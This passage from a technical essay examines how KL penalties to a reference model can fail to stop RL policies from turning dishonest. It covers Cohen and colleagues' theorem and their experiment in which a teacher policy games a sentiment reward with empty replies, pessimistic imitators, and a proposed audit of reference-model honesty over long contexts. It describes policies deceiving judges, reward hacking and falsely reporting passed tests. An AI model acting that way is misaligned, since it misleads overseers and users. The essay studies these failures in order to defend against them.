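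### Total and per-token KL

Two very different policies can both average only 0.0009 nats of KL per token. One differs from the reference by that amount at every token and is almost indistinguishable from it throughout. The other accumulates all 9.2 nats in the first few hundred tokens and writes as a different author from then on.

Averaging the penalty can also change the incentive to switch. The standard objective sums the penalty over all tokens. If an implementation divides that sum by the length of the response but doesn't divide the reward, the penalty for the switch over 10,000 tokens falls from 0.46 to about 0.00005.

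Controlling the total KL divergence does not solve the problem by itself. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the total and adjusted $\beta$ to reach it. The controller raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% when it was below. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at the same divergence, which made them easier to compare, but the controller did not control where in the text the policy diverged. A target of 10 nats would leave room for the entire 9.2-nat switch.

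The KL penalty covers whole trajectories, so it penalizes unusual plans as well as unusual sentences, but it grows only with the logarithm of a plan's rarity. A plan that the reference would follow once in a million trajectories incurs a penalty of at most 13.8 nats, one and a half times the maximum for a plan it would follow once in 10,000. One participant in the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting, as a general claim, that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans, so that a model can write elegant paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

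### Events the reference has never seen

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that a Bayesian reference can leave room for harmful behaviour even if its training data contains none. The paper's reference predicts the actions of a trusted demonstrator, such as a careful human, using Solomonoff induction. This method, which no computer can carry out exactly, averages the predictions of every possible program and gives a program $\ell$ bits long a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$.

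The theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never occurred in the agent's history and that a short program can recognize. When $E$ occurs, some policy can earn almost the highest achievable reward for the rest of the agent's life while staying close to the reference. Its total KL divergence from that point on is at most about

$$\Delta=K(E)+K(U)+K(u)+d\;\text{ bits}$$

In this bound, $K$ is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the function the agent maximizes, here its total reward, and $d$ is a constant. The number $u$ sets how much reward the policy aims for, multiplied by the probability the reference assigned to the history so far. One bit equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

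In the proof, Cohen and colleagues take any program $s$ that predicts the demonstrator and build a second program, $s'$, that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts the actions of a reward-maximizing agent. The program $s'$ is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than $s$, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $s$. Data from before $E$ doesn't change this ratio, because both programs give that data the same probabilities. The same construction works for every $s$, so the programs built this way together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior weight when $E$ happens. They all predict the same reward-maximizing policy from then on, so the $\log(1/w)$ limit applies with $w=2^{-\Delta}$.

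If $\Delta$ were 100 bits (an invented figure), the divergence over the agent's remaining life would be at most 69 nats, and with $\beta=0.05$ the penalty would be at most 3.5 in reward. The second program resembles the careful author who may turn persuasive partway through a document, except that a novel event triggers the change. A policy can copy the reference until such an event occurs, and by the chain rule the steps it copies add nothing to its total divergence.

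More training data helps little. A longer record of good behaviour counts against programs that would have predicted bad behaviour in it, but every $s'$ predicted that record as well as the corresponding $s$ did. More data can only make simple events no longer unprecedented, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step one trillion is unprecedented when it happens, but takes very few bits to describe. As a practical parallel, they cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

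RL could expose a reference language model to novel events of this kind. A new policy's text is absent from the reference's training data, and the combination of that text with a particular tool or judge may be absent too. The theorem shows that even perfect prediction of everything in the training data would not rule out a change in the model's predictions at such a point, but it does not show that a real model's predictions would change.

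Other measures of distance from the reference can be worse than KL. Total variation distance compares probabilities directly and never exceeds 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a limit on this distance replaces the KL constraint, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are those that maximize reward. This holds even if the reference is the trusted demonstrator itself. Under a KL constraint, any action with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the policy. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, would penalize the switch in the two-author example much more heavily. The divergence is at most $1/w-1$, or 9,999, compared with 9.2 for KL, and neither bound grows with length.

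### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To look for the same effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model wrote the student's lines, and the policy wrote the teacher's, with the same base model as its reference. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

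The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they made it large enough to prevent this, the policy learned nothing. They therefore built the policy so that it could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode. They trained only a single layer, which adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

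The policy with 20 nats learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because these exchanges were short, more of them fit, and the policy made room for still more by switching from double to single line spacing. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After that, the reference also predicted empty replies, so each further one added very little. The policies with 10 nats used almost all of their allowed divergence to move toward empty replies, which left too little to produce them reliably or to change the line spacing.

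Cohen and colleagues note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, silence is more probable under Mixtral than among the people it imitates, as their theory predicts. But they did not measure how often silence occurs in the training data. Web text may include worksheets and templates with the speakers' lines left blank, and a model trained on these would correctly predict more blank lines after the first few.

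They then retrained the policies on longer, 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with 10 nats, and they became more frequent with 20. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens allows the same average divergence per token as 10 nats over 256, yet the policy with the larger total gave empty replies more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL divergence instead of the per-token average.

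They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose each side, with 95% confidence intervals ranging from ±2.2 to ±5.1 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

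The policy with the larger budget was usually judged worse, even though the optimization had worked correctly. The policy could get a high score by staying silent.

### Whether this applies to real references

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that nobody uses Solomonoff induction as a reference model. They argue that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there could also appear as machine learning systems become more careful. Their experiment confirms only part of the theory. In the theorem, the harmful policy is simple because a short program can specify reward maximization. They say they have not tested that step, and the silence in their experiment is simple for a different reason.

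Real references can also fail in the opposite direction, by being too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies references trained to imitate experts at continuous control tasks, where an action is a set of numbers such as motor forces. When such a reference predicts actions with too little variance, the KL term and its gradient become extremely large. In one test, narrowing the reference's predictions while keeping its average action fixed made training unstable or stopped it from improving. Such a reference would heavily penalize any departure, even a harmless one. A language model may spread probability too widely in some unfamiliar contexts and be overconfident in others, and we can't tell from the theorem which will happen.

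A second objection is that silence is not dishonest, and it is also unusually repetitive. An empty reply makes another one more likely through copying alone, as in the earlier experiments where models repeated sentences or random strings. Copying could therefore explain why silence incurs a low KL penalty after the first few replies, without any inference about the teacher's character. A policy that deceives a judge has to keep producing new falsehoods, and copying would not lower the penalty for those. The experiment shows that a policy can find and use a change in its reference's predictions, but the change it found may be one of the easiest to exploit.

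The limit of $\log(1/w)$ also assumes that the reference contains a coherent author of the kind the reward favours. Without one, the policy incurs a separate penalty for each false claim. If each false claim added 0.5 nats, for example, 200 claims would add 100 nats. If the first few claims shifted the reference to a persuasive author, the total might stay below 10 nats. Which case applies depends on how models generalize. Persona experiments by Joshi, Bigelow, Arora and their colleagues suggest that models can represent such authors, but those experiments mostly tested short answers to quiz questions, not long arguments.

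In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compares the experiment to adversarial examples, images that an attacker changes very slightly to fool a classifier. The small KL budget corresponds to the small change. The reader wonders whether a penalty at several scales would help, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the text would have to look normal. But if the same procedure summarizes the policy's texts and the reference's texts, the divergence between the summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts, which is at most 9.2 nats in the two-author example. A summary penalty could add protection only if it had a larger coefficient or used a separate model to judge the summaries.

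### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a different reference, the *pessimistic imitator* from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). A Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of its models, so an action stays possible as long as one model with some weight gives it nonzero probability. The pessimistic imitator instead assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

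To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Applied to the next claim in the two-author example, with both authors plausible, the calculation looks like this:

| Next claim | Careful author | Persuasive author | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
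| True | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| False | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 59% |

The persuader can no longer make the KL penalty for falsehoods small. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the demonstrator's prior weight, the demonstrator stays among the plausible models at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$.

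Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also update the posterior only on actions that the demonstrator chose, so the imitator's own actions do not count as evidence about whom it is imitating. An ordinary language model does not distinguish between the demonstrator's actions and its own when it conditions on its context.

The guarantee requires the imitator to ask for help, which takes up the demonstrator's time, although the requests become rarer as the imitator learns. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. In a toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, and the imitator considers about half a million models of how she does it. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. At most steps, however, no client needed a recommendation and every model agreed to do nothing.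 At the roughly 12,300 steps when a client did need one, the imitator asked for help about 4% of the time.

Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several models in place of the full set, but they hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models from the start. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post about the imitator, defends this assumption by arguing that the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator it models.

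The restriction may also rule out useful behaviour. One reply in the LessWrong discussion argues that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another adds that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this point. They describe their proposal as a way to do somewhat better than humans without catastrophe, and they do not claim that it achieves the best possible performance.

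The guarantee also falls short for honesty because it is relative to the demonstrator, which for a base model is everyone who wrote its training text. Those authors include some who are persuasive and careless. Even a perfect imitation would give each of them their true weight $w$, and the policy could still switch to one of them while adding at most $\log(1/w)$ nats of KL divergence. Pessimism removes harmful authors to whom the reference wrongly assigns probability, but removing the real ones would require demonstrations from honest authors only.

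### Proposals that do not rely on KL

Some of the same researchers have also proposed safeguards that need no KL penalty. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider estimating an upper limit on the probability that an action violates a given safety specification, and using that limit to block dangerous actions while the agent runs. The limit depends on the context, which an honesty check for long trajectories would also require, but a developer would first have to specify what counts as honesty.

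In the 2025 theorem, an unprecedented event gives the policy a chance to diverge at little KL penalty. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) treats such an event as a danger instead. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very bad reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, a new strategy can add little and risks a large loss. When the agent's expected value falls to $-1$ or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another AI policy.

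As a simplified example, suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 if things continue as before and $-L$ if they go wrong. It hands over control when the probability of the bad outcome reaches $2/(L+1)$. If $L$ is one million, this threshold is about 2 in a million, or roughly $2^{-19}$. Ignoring constants, a novel event that takes fewer than 19 bits to describe would be enough to trigger the handover, because the agent's prior gives at least that much weight to worlds where such an event leads to disaster.

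To learn, the agent also sometimes follows a randomly chosen mentor, less and less often as it gains experience. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that the reward-maximizing part of the agent never causes an event that a sufficiently short program can recognize unless a mentor has caused it first. A larger $L$ protects against more complex events, but their bound on the learning overhead grows at least with the square of $L$. Like Solomonoff induction, the ideal version of the agent cannot be computed.

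This protection would do little against ordinary dishonesty. Recognizing a subtle falsehood in open-ended text may take a very long program, which would put the falsehood outside the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only events that no mentor has yet caused, so once a mentor has made a recognizable kind of false claim, the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from making similar ones.

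## How to audit a reference model at the lengths where it will be used

Whether a policy can exploit a reference model depends on how the reference's honesty changes along the policy's trajectories, and a developer can measure that change. Most of the necessary methods are already published, but nobody appears to have combined them into such an audit, so the design below is a proposal.

### The quantity to measure

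Let $c$ be a prefix of $n$ tokens by writer $w$, and let $q$ be a question with a known true answer and a plausible false one. The audit estimates the reference's average log odds on the true answer:

$$L_w(n)=\mathbb{E}_{c,q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{true}\mid c,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{false}\mid c,q)}\right]$$

A short-prompt audit measures only one point on this curve, $L(0)$, where there is no prefix. Training with a KL penalty depends on the rest of the curve, for prefixes that the policy has written.

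The reward and $\beta$ determine how high the curve has to be. If the judge scores the false answer higher by $\Delta r$, the optimal policy's log odds on the truth are $L-\Delta r/\beta$, ignoring the answer's effect on later text. With the earlier values of $\Delta r=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy is more likely to give the true answer than the false one only where $L$ is above 3. To keep false answers below 5%, $L$ would have to be at least 5.9, so the reference itself could give the false answer at most about 0.26% of the time.

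*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Highly capable models tended to answer over 70% of the neutral questions correctly, but no model shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases under pressure. An audit of a reference model can separate the two by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly on a short prompt. If the model then prefers the false answer after a long prefix, lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the error.

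### Why sampling short answers misses a rare author

Suppose the persuasive author has a prior weight of 0.0001, as in the earlier example. The chance that 1,000 independent samples include at least one by this author is

$$1-0.9999^{1000}\approx 9.5\%$$

It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one from the persuader. Even then, the developer might not notice, because the careful author also makes mistakes. On average, 1,000 answers contain 10.06 falsehoods with the persuader in the mixture and 10 without it, and chance alone moves the count by about three in either direction.

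The problem is worse for rarer behaviours. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behaviour's probability is well below $1/n$, the average over $n$ samples is almost always zero. A developer who sees no falsehoods in 1,000 answers therefore cannot tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

### Scoring answers instead of counting them

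Sampling discards nearly all of the information in a model's next-token probabilities. The auditor can instead supply the true and false answers and measure the probability of each. Scoring a fixed output needs only one pass through the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to calculate an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour.

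Scoring helps most when behaviour has only started to shift. In the two-author example, the rate of falsehoods rises from 1.006% with no prefix to 1.07% after 50 tokens. A developer would have to sample about 370,000 answers at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Scoring gives both rates directly, and using the same questions at both lengths removes the variation between questions.

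Even a precise measurement on short prompts doesn't show how the model will behave on long ones. A developer who measures 1.006% still can't tell whether the last 0.006% comes from a rare persuader or from ordinary mistakes. The persuader becomes visible only when its weight grows, so the audit also needs long prefixes.

A fixed answer is also only one way to state a fact. Jones and colleagues warn that the probability of a specific output may not reflect how often a model produces something equivalent. Questions with one-word answers reduce this problem, and the auditor can sample full answers to a smaller set of questions as a check.

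An average can hide the worst prefixes too. If $L$ is 5 on nine out of ten prefixes and −3 on the tenth, the average is 4.2, which looks safe. Jones and colleagues estimate the tail by converting each probability $p$ to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and fitting a straight line through the ten highest scores, against the logarithm of the number of queries. For example, if the worst prefix in 100 gives a falsehood a probability of 1%, and the worst in 1,000 gives it 5%, the line predicts 14% for the worst in 10,000 and 28% for the worst in 100,000.

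They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The method assumes that the audit and the later use draw queries from the same distribution, so it can extend an audit to more trajectories of the same kind, but not to longer trajectories or a different policy.

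For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. The method targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a single output token, so an auditor would have to adapt it to whole answers.

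### The design, step by step

1. **Choose the questions.** Collect several hundred factual questions on subjects that the trajectories don't discuss, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Keep the ones that the reference answers correctly on a short prompt.
2. **Collect trajectories.** Sample them from the current policy on its real training tasks, including any tool output.
3. **Cut them at several lengths.** Lengths that grow by a constant factor, such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, cover a wide range with few measurements. Use the same trajectories at every length, since otherwise the longest prefixes come only from the tasks that take longest.
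4. **Insert one question at a time.** Add each question to a fresh copy of the prefix, so that earlier questions don't become part of the context.
5. **Score the reference.** Record the log odds for every pair of prefix and question, not only the average.
6. **Repeat with other writers.** Use prefixes of equal length from the reference itself and from people, as in the control with three writers proposed earlier.
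7. **Repeat with the policy's false claims corrected.** This keeps the length and most of the style but removes the falsehoods.

The wording of an inserted question can change the result. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) placed a false version of a simple fact in a nine-sentence text and asked what was true "according to the text". Pythia-2.8B, a small base model, gave the false answer in all 72 trials, although it had answered 20 of the 24 underlying questions correctly without the text. Answering from the text is a sensible reading of that question and not evidence of dishonesty, so the audit should avoid both that wording and questions about facts that appear in the prefix.

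The words just before the answer can also indicate a new author. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which their developer trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests. One of the most effective ways they found to get true answers was to drop the chat format, present the text as a transcript with commentary, and end it with the label "Unbiased AI:". An inserted question that looks like the start of an exam could lead the reference to predict a more careful author than the trajectory implies. The auditor should try several transitions into the question, including one in the style of the surrounding text.

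A complementary test uses the policy's own false claims instead of inserted questions. The auditor finds one, such as "all tests passed" after output that shows a failure, writes a true version of the same length, and scores both in place with the reference model. This is closest to what the KL penalty does in training. But it covers only claims that the policy has already made, and there is no short-prompt answer to compare them with.

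The idea of correcting the history comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. In their task, a model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline from the first turn with an error-free history is due to length, and any further decline as the error rate rises is due to the errors.

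Both effects appeared. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate after 100 correct turns, but they still made more errors when the history contained more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every previous answer was wrong. A reference model probably can't benefit from such reasoning, because it scores each token without first writing its own. The task also tests arithmetic and lookup rather than honesty.

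Results on such tasks also depend on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that its models kept a counter accurate in conditions where the running total failed, because the counter only had to increase by one each turn. It also criticizes related work for not comparing injected text with an irrelevant block at least as long. In the audit, the human prefixes provide that comparison.

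### Reading the results

| What is happening | Policy's text | Policy's text, corrected | Reference's own text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference infers a less honest author from style | $L$ falls | Falls nearly as much | Little change | Little change |
| The reference responds to the false claims | $L$ falls | Mostly recovers | Little change | Little change |
| Long context degrades its answers in general | $L$ falls | Falls as much | Falls as much | Falls as much |
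| No shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The second row covers both copying and inference about the author, but a large fall would favour inference because the trajectory never mentions the subjects of the questions.

Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose $L$ starts at 4.6 and, after 32,000 tokens, has fallen to 1.0 with the policy's text, 3.9 with human text and 4.0 with the reference's own text. About 0.7 of the 3.6 nats lost with the policy's text would then come from length alone and 2.9 from the writer. After human text, $L$ is still above 3, so the reference favours the truth strongly enough to outweigh the reward advantage from before. The policy would give the false answer 88% of the time after its own text.

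Neither control is perfect. A base model's own samples can become incoherent, so a fall on those prefixes may reflect poor text more than length. Few human-written texts on the same tasks run to 64,000 tokens, and a book or a long technical log differs from a trajectory in more ways than who wrote it. If RL starts from the reference model, the reference's own samples are also the policy's samples at step zero, which makes them a useful baseline for later checkpoints.

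### What researchers have measured at long lengths

No published study appears to measure a base model's honesty at different prefix lengths. In an experiment that comes fairly close, Arora and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on CREAK, a set of true and false statements about common knowledge, while adding correctly labelled examples to the context. Because all the labels were correct, the experiment can't show what a dishonest prefix would do. The tuned models in the same work had context windows of at most 8,192 tokens, an eighth of the response length Ivison and colleagues allow.

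Casademunt and colleagues measured honesty directly, though on a tuned model. They put a varying number of Qwen3-32B's own truthful answers to TruthfulQA in its context, then asked it questions on censored topics. Another model rated each response from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Honesty was well above the baseline with examples, but it began to drop at 32. They had expected it to keep rising, as many-shot results suggest. They varied the number of examples on ten development questions, so the shape of the curve is uncertain.

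They then replaced the truthful answers with random chat responses, and honesty still improved notably. They conclude that most of the gain comes from filling the context, not from its content. This may be because the developer trained the censorship mainly on short conversations, so it weakens in longer ones. An audit that compared the policy's text only with an empty prompt would wrongly attribute such a change to the policy.

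There is far more evidence on *fabrication*, in which a model answers a question about something its documents do not mention. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports each model's lowest fabrication rate across temperatures and hardware. With 32,000 tokens of documents, 7 of 35 models had rates below 10%, but with 200,000 tokens, no model was below 10%. The best model at 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next 80B, rose from 7.0% at the shorter length to 10.3%.

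*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) found larger changes, and not always in the same direction. GLM-4.6's fabrication rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the context grew. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate was 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. At 32,000 tokens, the two sets of results for what seems to be the same model differ by a factor of almost six, perhaps because the best settings were selected only for the first. Some of these rates change so much with length that a measurement at one length is a poor guide to another. But the models are assistants searching for facts in documents, and a failed search can produce a fabrication without any change of author.

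### Fitting a curve and extending it

Long prefixes take a lot of compute to process, so a developer may want to measure $L$ at short lengths, fit a formula such as the power law or the Bayesian law, and extrapolate. The main difficulty is that very different curves can start the same way.

Suppose two reference models each mix a careful author, who states falsehoods 1% of the time, with a less honest one. Suppose also that each token of the policy's text adds 0.001 nats of evidence for the less honest author. In the first model, the less honest author has a prior of 0.0001 and states falsehoods 60% of the time. In the second, that author has a prior of 0.00059 and states falsehoods 11% of the time.

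| Prefix length | Falsehoods, first reference | Falsehoods, second reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.006% | 1.006% |
| 2,000 | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| 4,000 | 1.32% | 1.31% |
| 8,000 | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 16,000 | 59.9% | 11.0% |

The early part of the curve depends almost entirely on the product of the author's prior and its extra falsehoods, which is the same in both cases. Measurements up to 4,000 tokens therefore can't determine where the curve will level off, even if the developer chose the right formula. The wrong formula may make the forecast worse. For example, a straight line through the first reference's rates at 0 and 4,000 tokens predicts 2.3% at 16,000.

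In Arora and colleagues' synthetic experiments with a 4-layer network, the choice of formula made little difference once half the curve was used for fitting. Fitting the first 5% of the points gave errors on the rest that ranged from 0.058 to 0.165, depending on the formula. Fitting the first half gave errors between 0.029 and 0.031 for all four formulas.

Behaviour can also change beyond the measured range for reasons that this kind of curve doesn't describe. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested how well models recalled facts from a long document in four formats. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model scored between 98% and 100% in every format, so a fitted curve would have been flat. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy then differed between formats by 11.7 percentage points at 256,000 tokens and 20.0 points at 512,000. Gemini Flash's differed by 5.0 and 6.7 points at the same lengths, so Claude Sonnet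 5's results would not have predicted Gemini Flash's.

It is safer to measure at the full length of the longest trajectories and use a fitted curve only for lengths between those measured. The extra compute is modest for a developer who plans to use a KL penalty, because training will run the reference over complete trajectories anyway.

### Why an audit expires

An audit of a frozen reference remains accurate for the prefixes it used, but the policy soon stops writing those prefixes. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) measured how quickly this happens in on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher to a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Before training, the student wrote eight responses to each of 48 queries, and the researchers saved 32 positions from each. After 40 training steps, 99.15% of the nonempty prefixes had become less likely under the student.

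That figure sounds more dramatic than it is. For text drawn from the initial policy $\pi_0$, the average change in log-probability under a later policy $\pi_k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_0}\big[\log\pi_k(c)-\log\pi_0(c)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

which can never be positive. Almost any training makes a policy's old text less likely on average, and a prefix can become less likely because of a few changes in wording that don't affect the reference's view of the author.

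The change in length is more worrying for an audit. The student's saved responses to the 48 queries averaged 759 tokens before training and 8,171 after 40 steps, so an audit of the earlier responses would have covered, on average, less than a tenth of the later length. These results come from distillation on mathematics, and RL with a KL penalty may change a policy more slowly.

A developer therefore needs to collect fresh trajectories periodically during training. It would be reasonable to repeat the audit whenever the average trajectory length has grown by half, or whenever the policy's KL divergence from the last audited checkpoint passes a set limit. It would also be reasonable to repeat it when the training tasks, the tools or the judge change, since each can change what the policy writes.

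If the reference itself changes, even the old scores stop being valid. This happens when a developer adapts it to the policy's prefixes, and some training methods do it by design. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during preference training with methods such as DPO. Their *hard update* copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. Their *soft update* mixes the two sets of weights at every step:

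$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, the original weights make up only 0.01% of the reference after ten steps. This $\alpha$ is in the range that worked best in tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Hard updates with $\tau=512$ worked well on both tasks.

They report better results than with a fixed reference. DPO's win rate improved by 8.4% on one summarization task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. At the same KL divergence from the initial model, their methods also scored higher on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. They argue that moving away from the initial model is not bad in itself if the metrics improve. But GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and a reference meant to protect honesty has to work even when the judge prefers a persuasive falsehood.

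In the earlier example, training against a fixed reference raises the policy's rate of false answers from 1% to 17%. If that policy becomes the new reference and training again reaches its optimum, the rate rises to 80%, and after a third round it is 99%. The KL divergence from the current reference can look moderate in every round. A developer who uses hard updates would have to audit each new reference before training against it. With soft updates, the reference changes at every step, so the developer can audit only a sample of the references.
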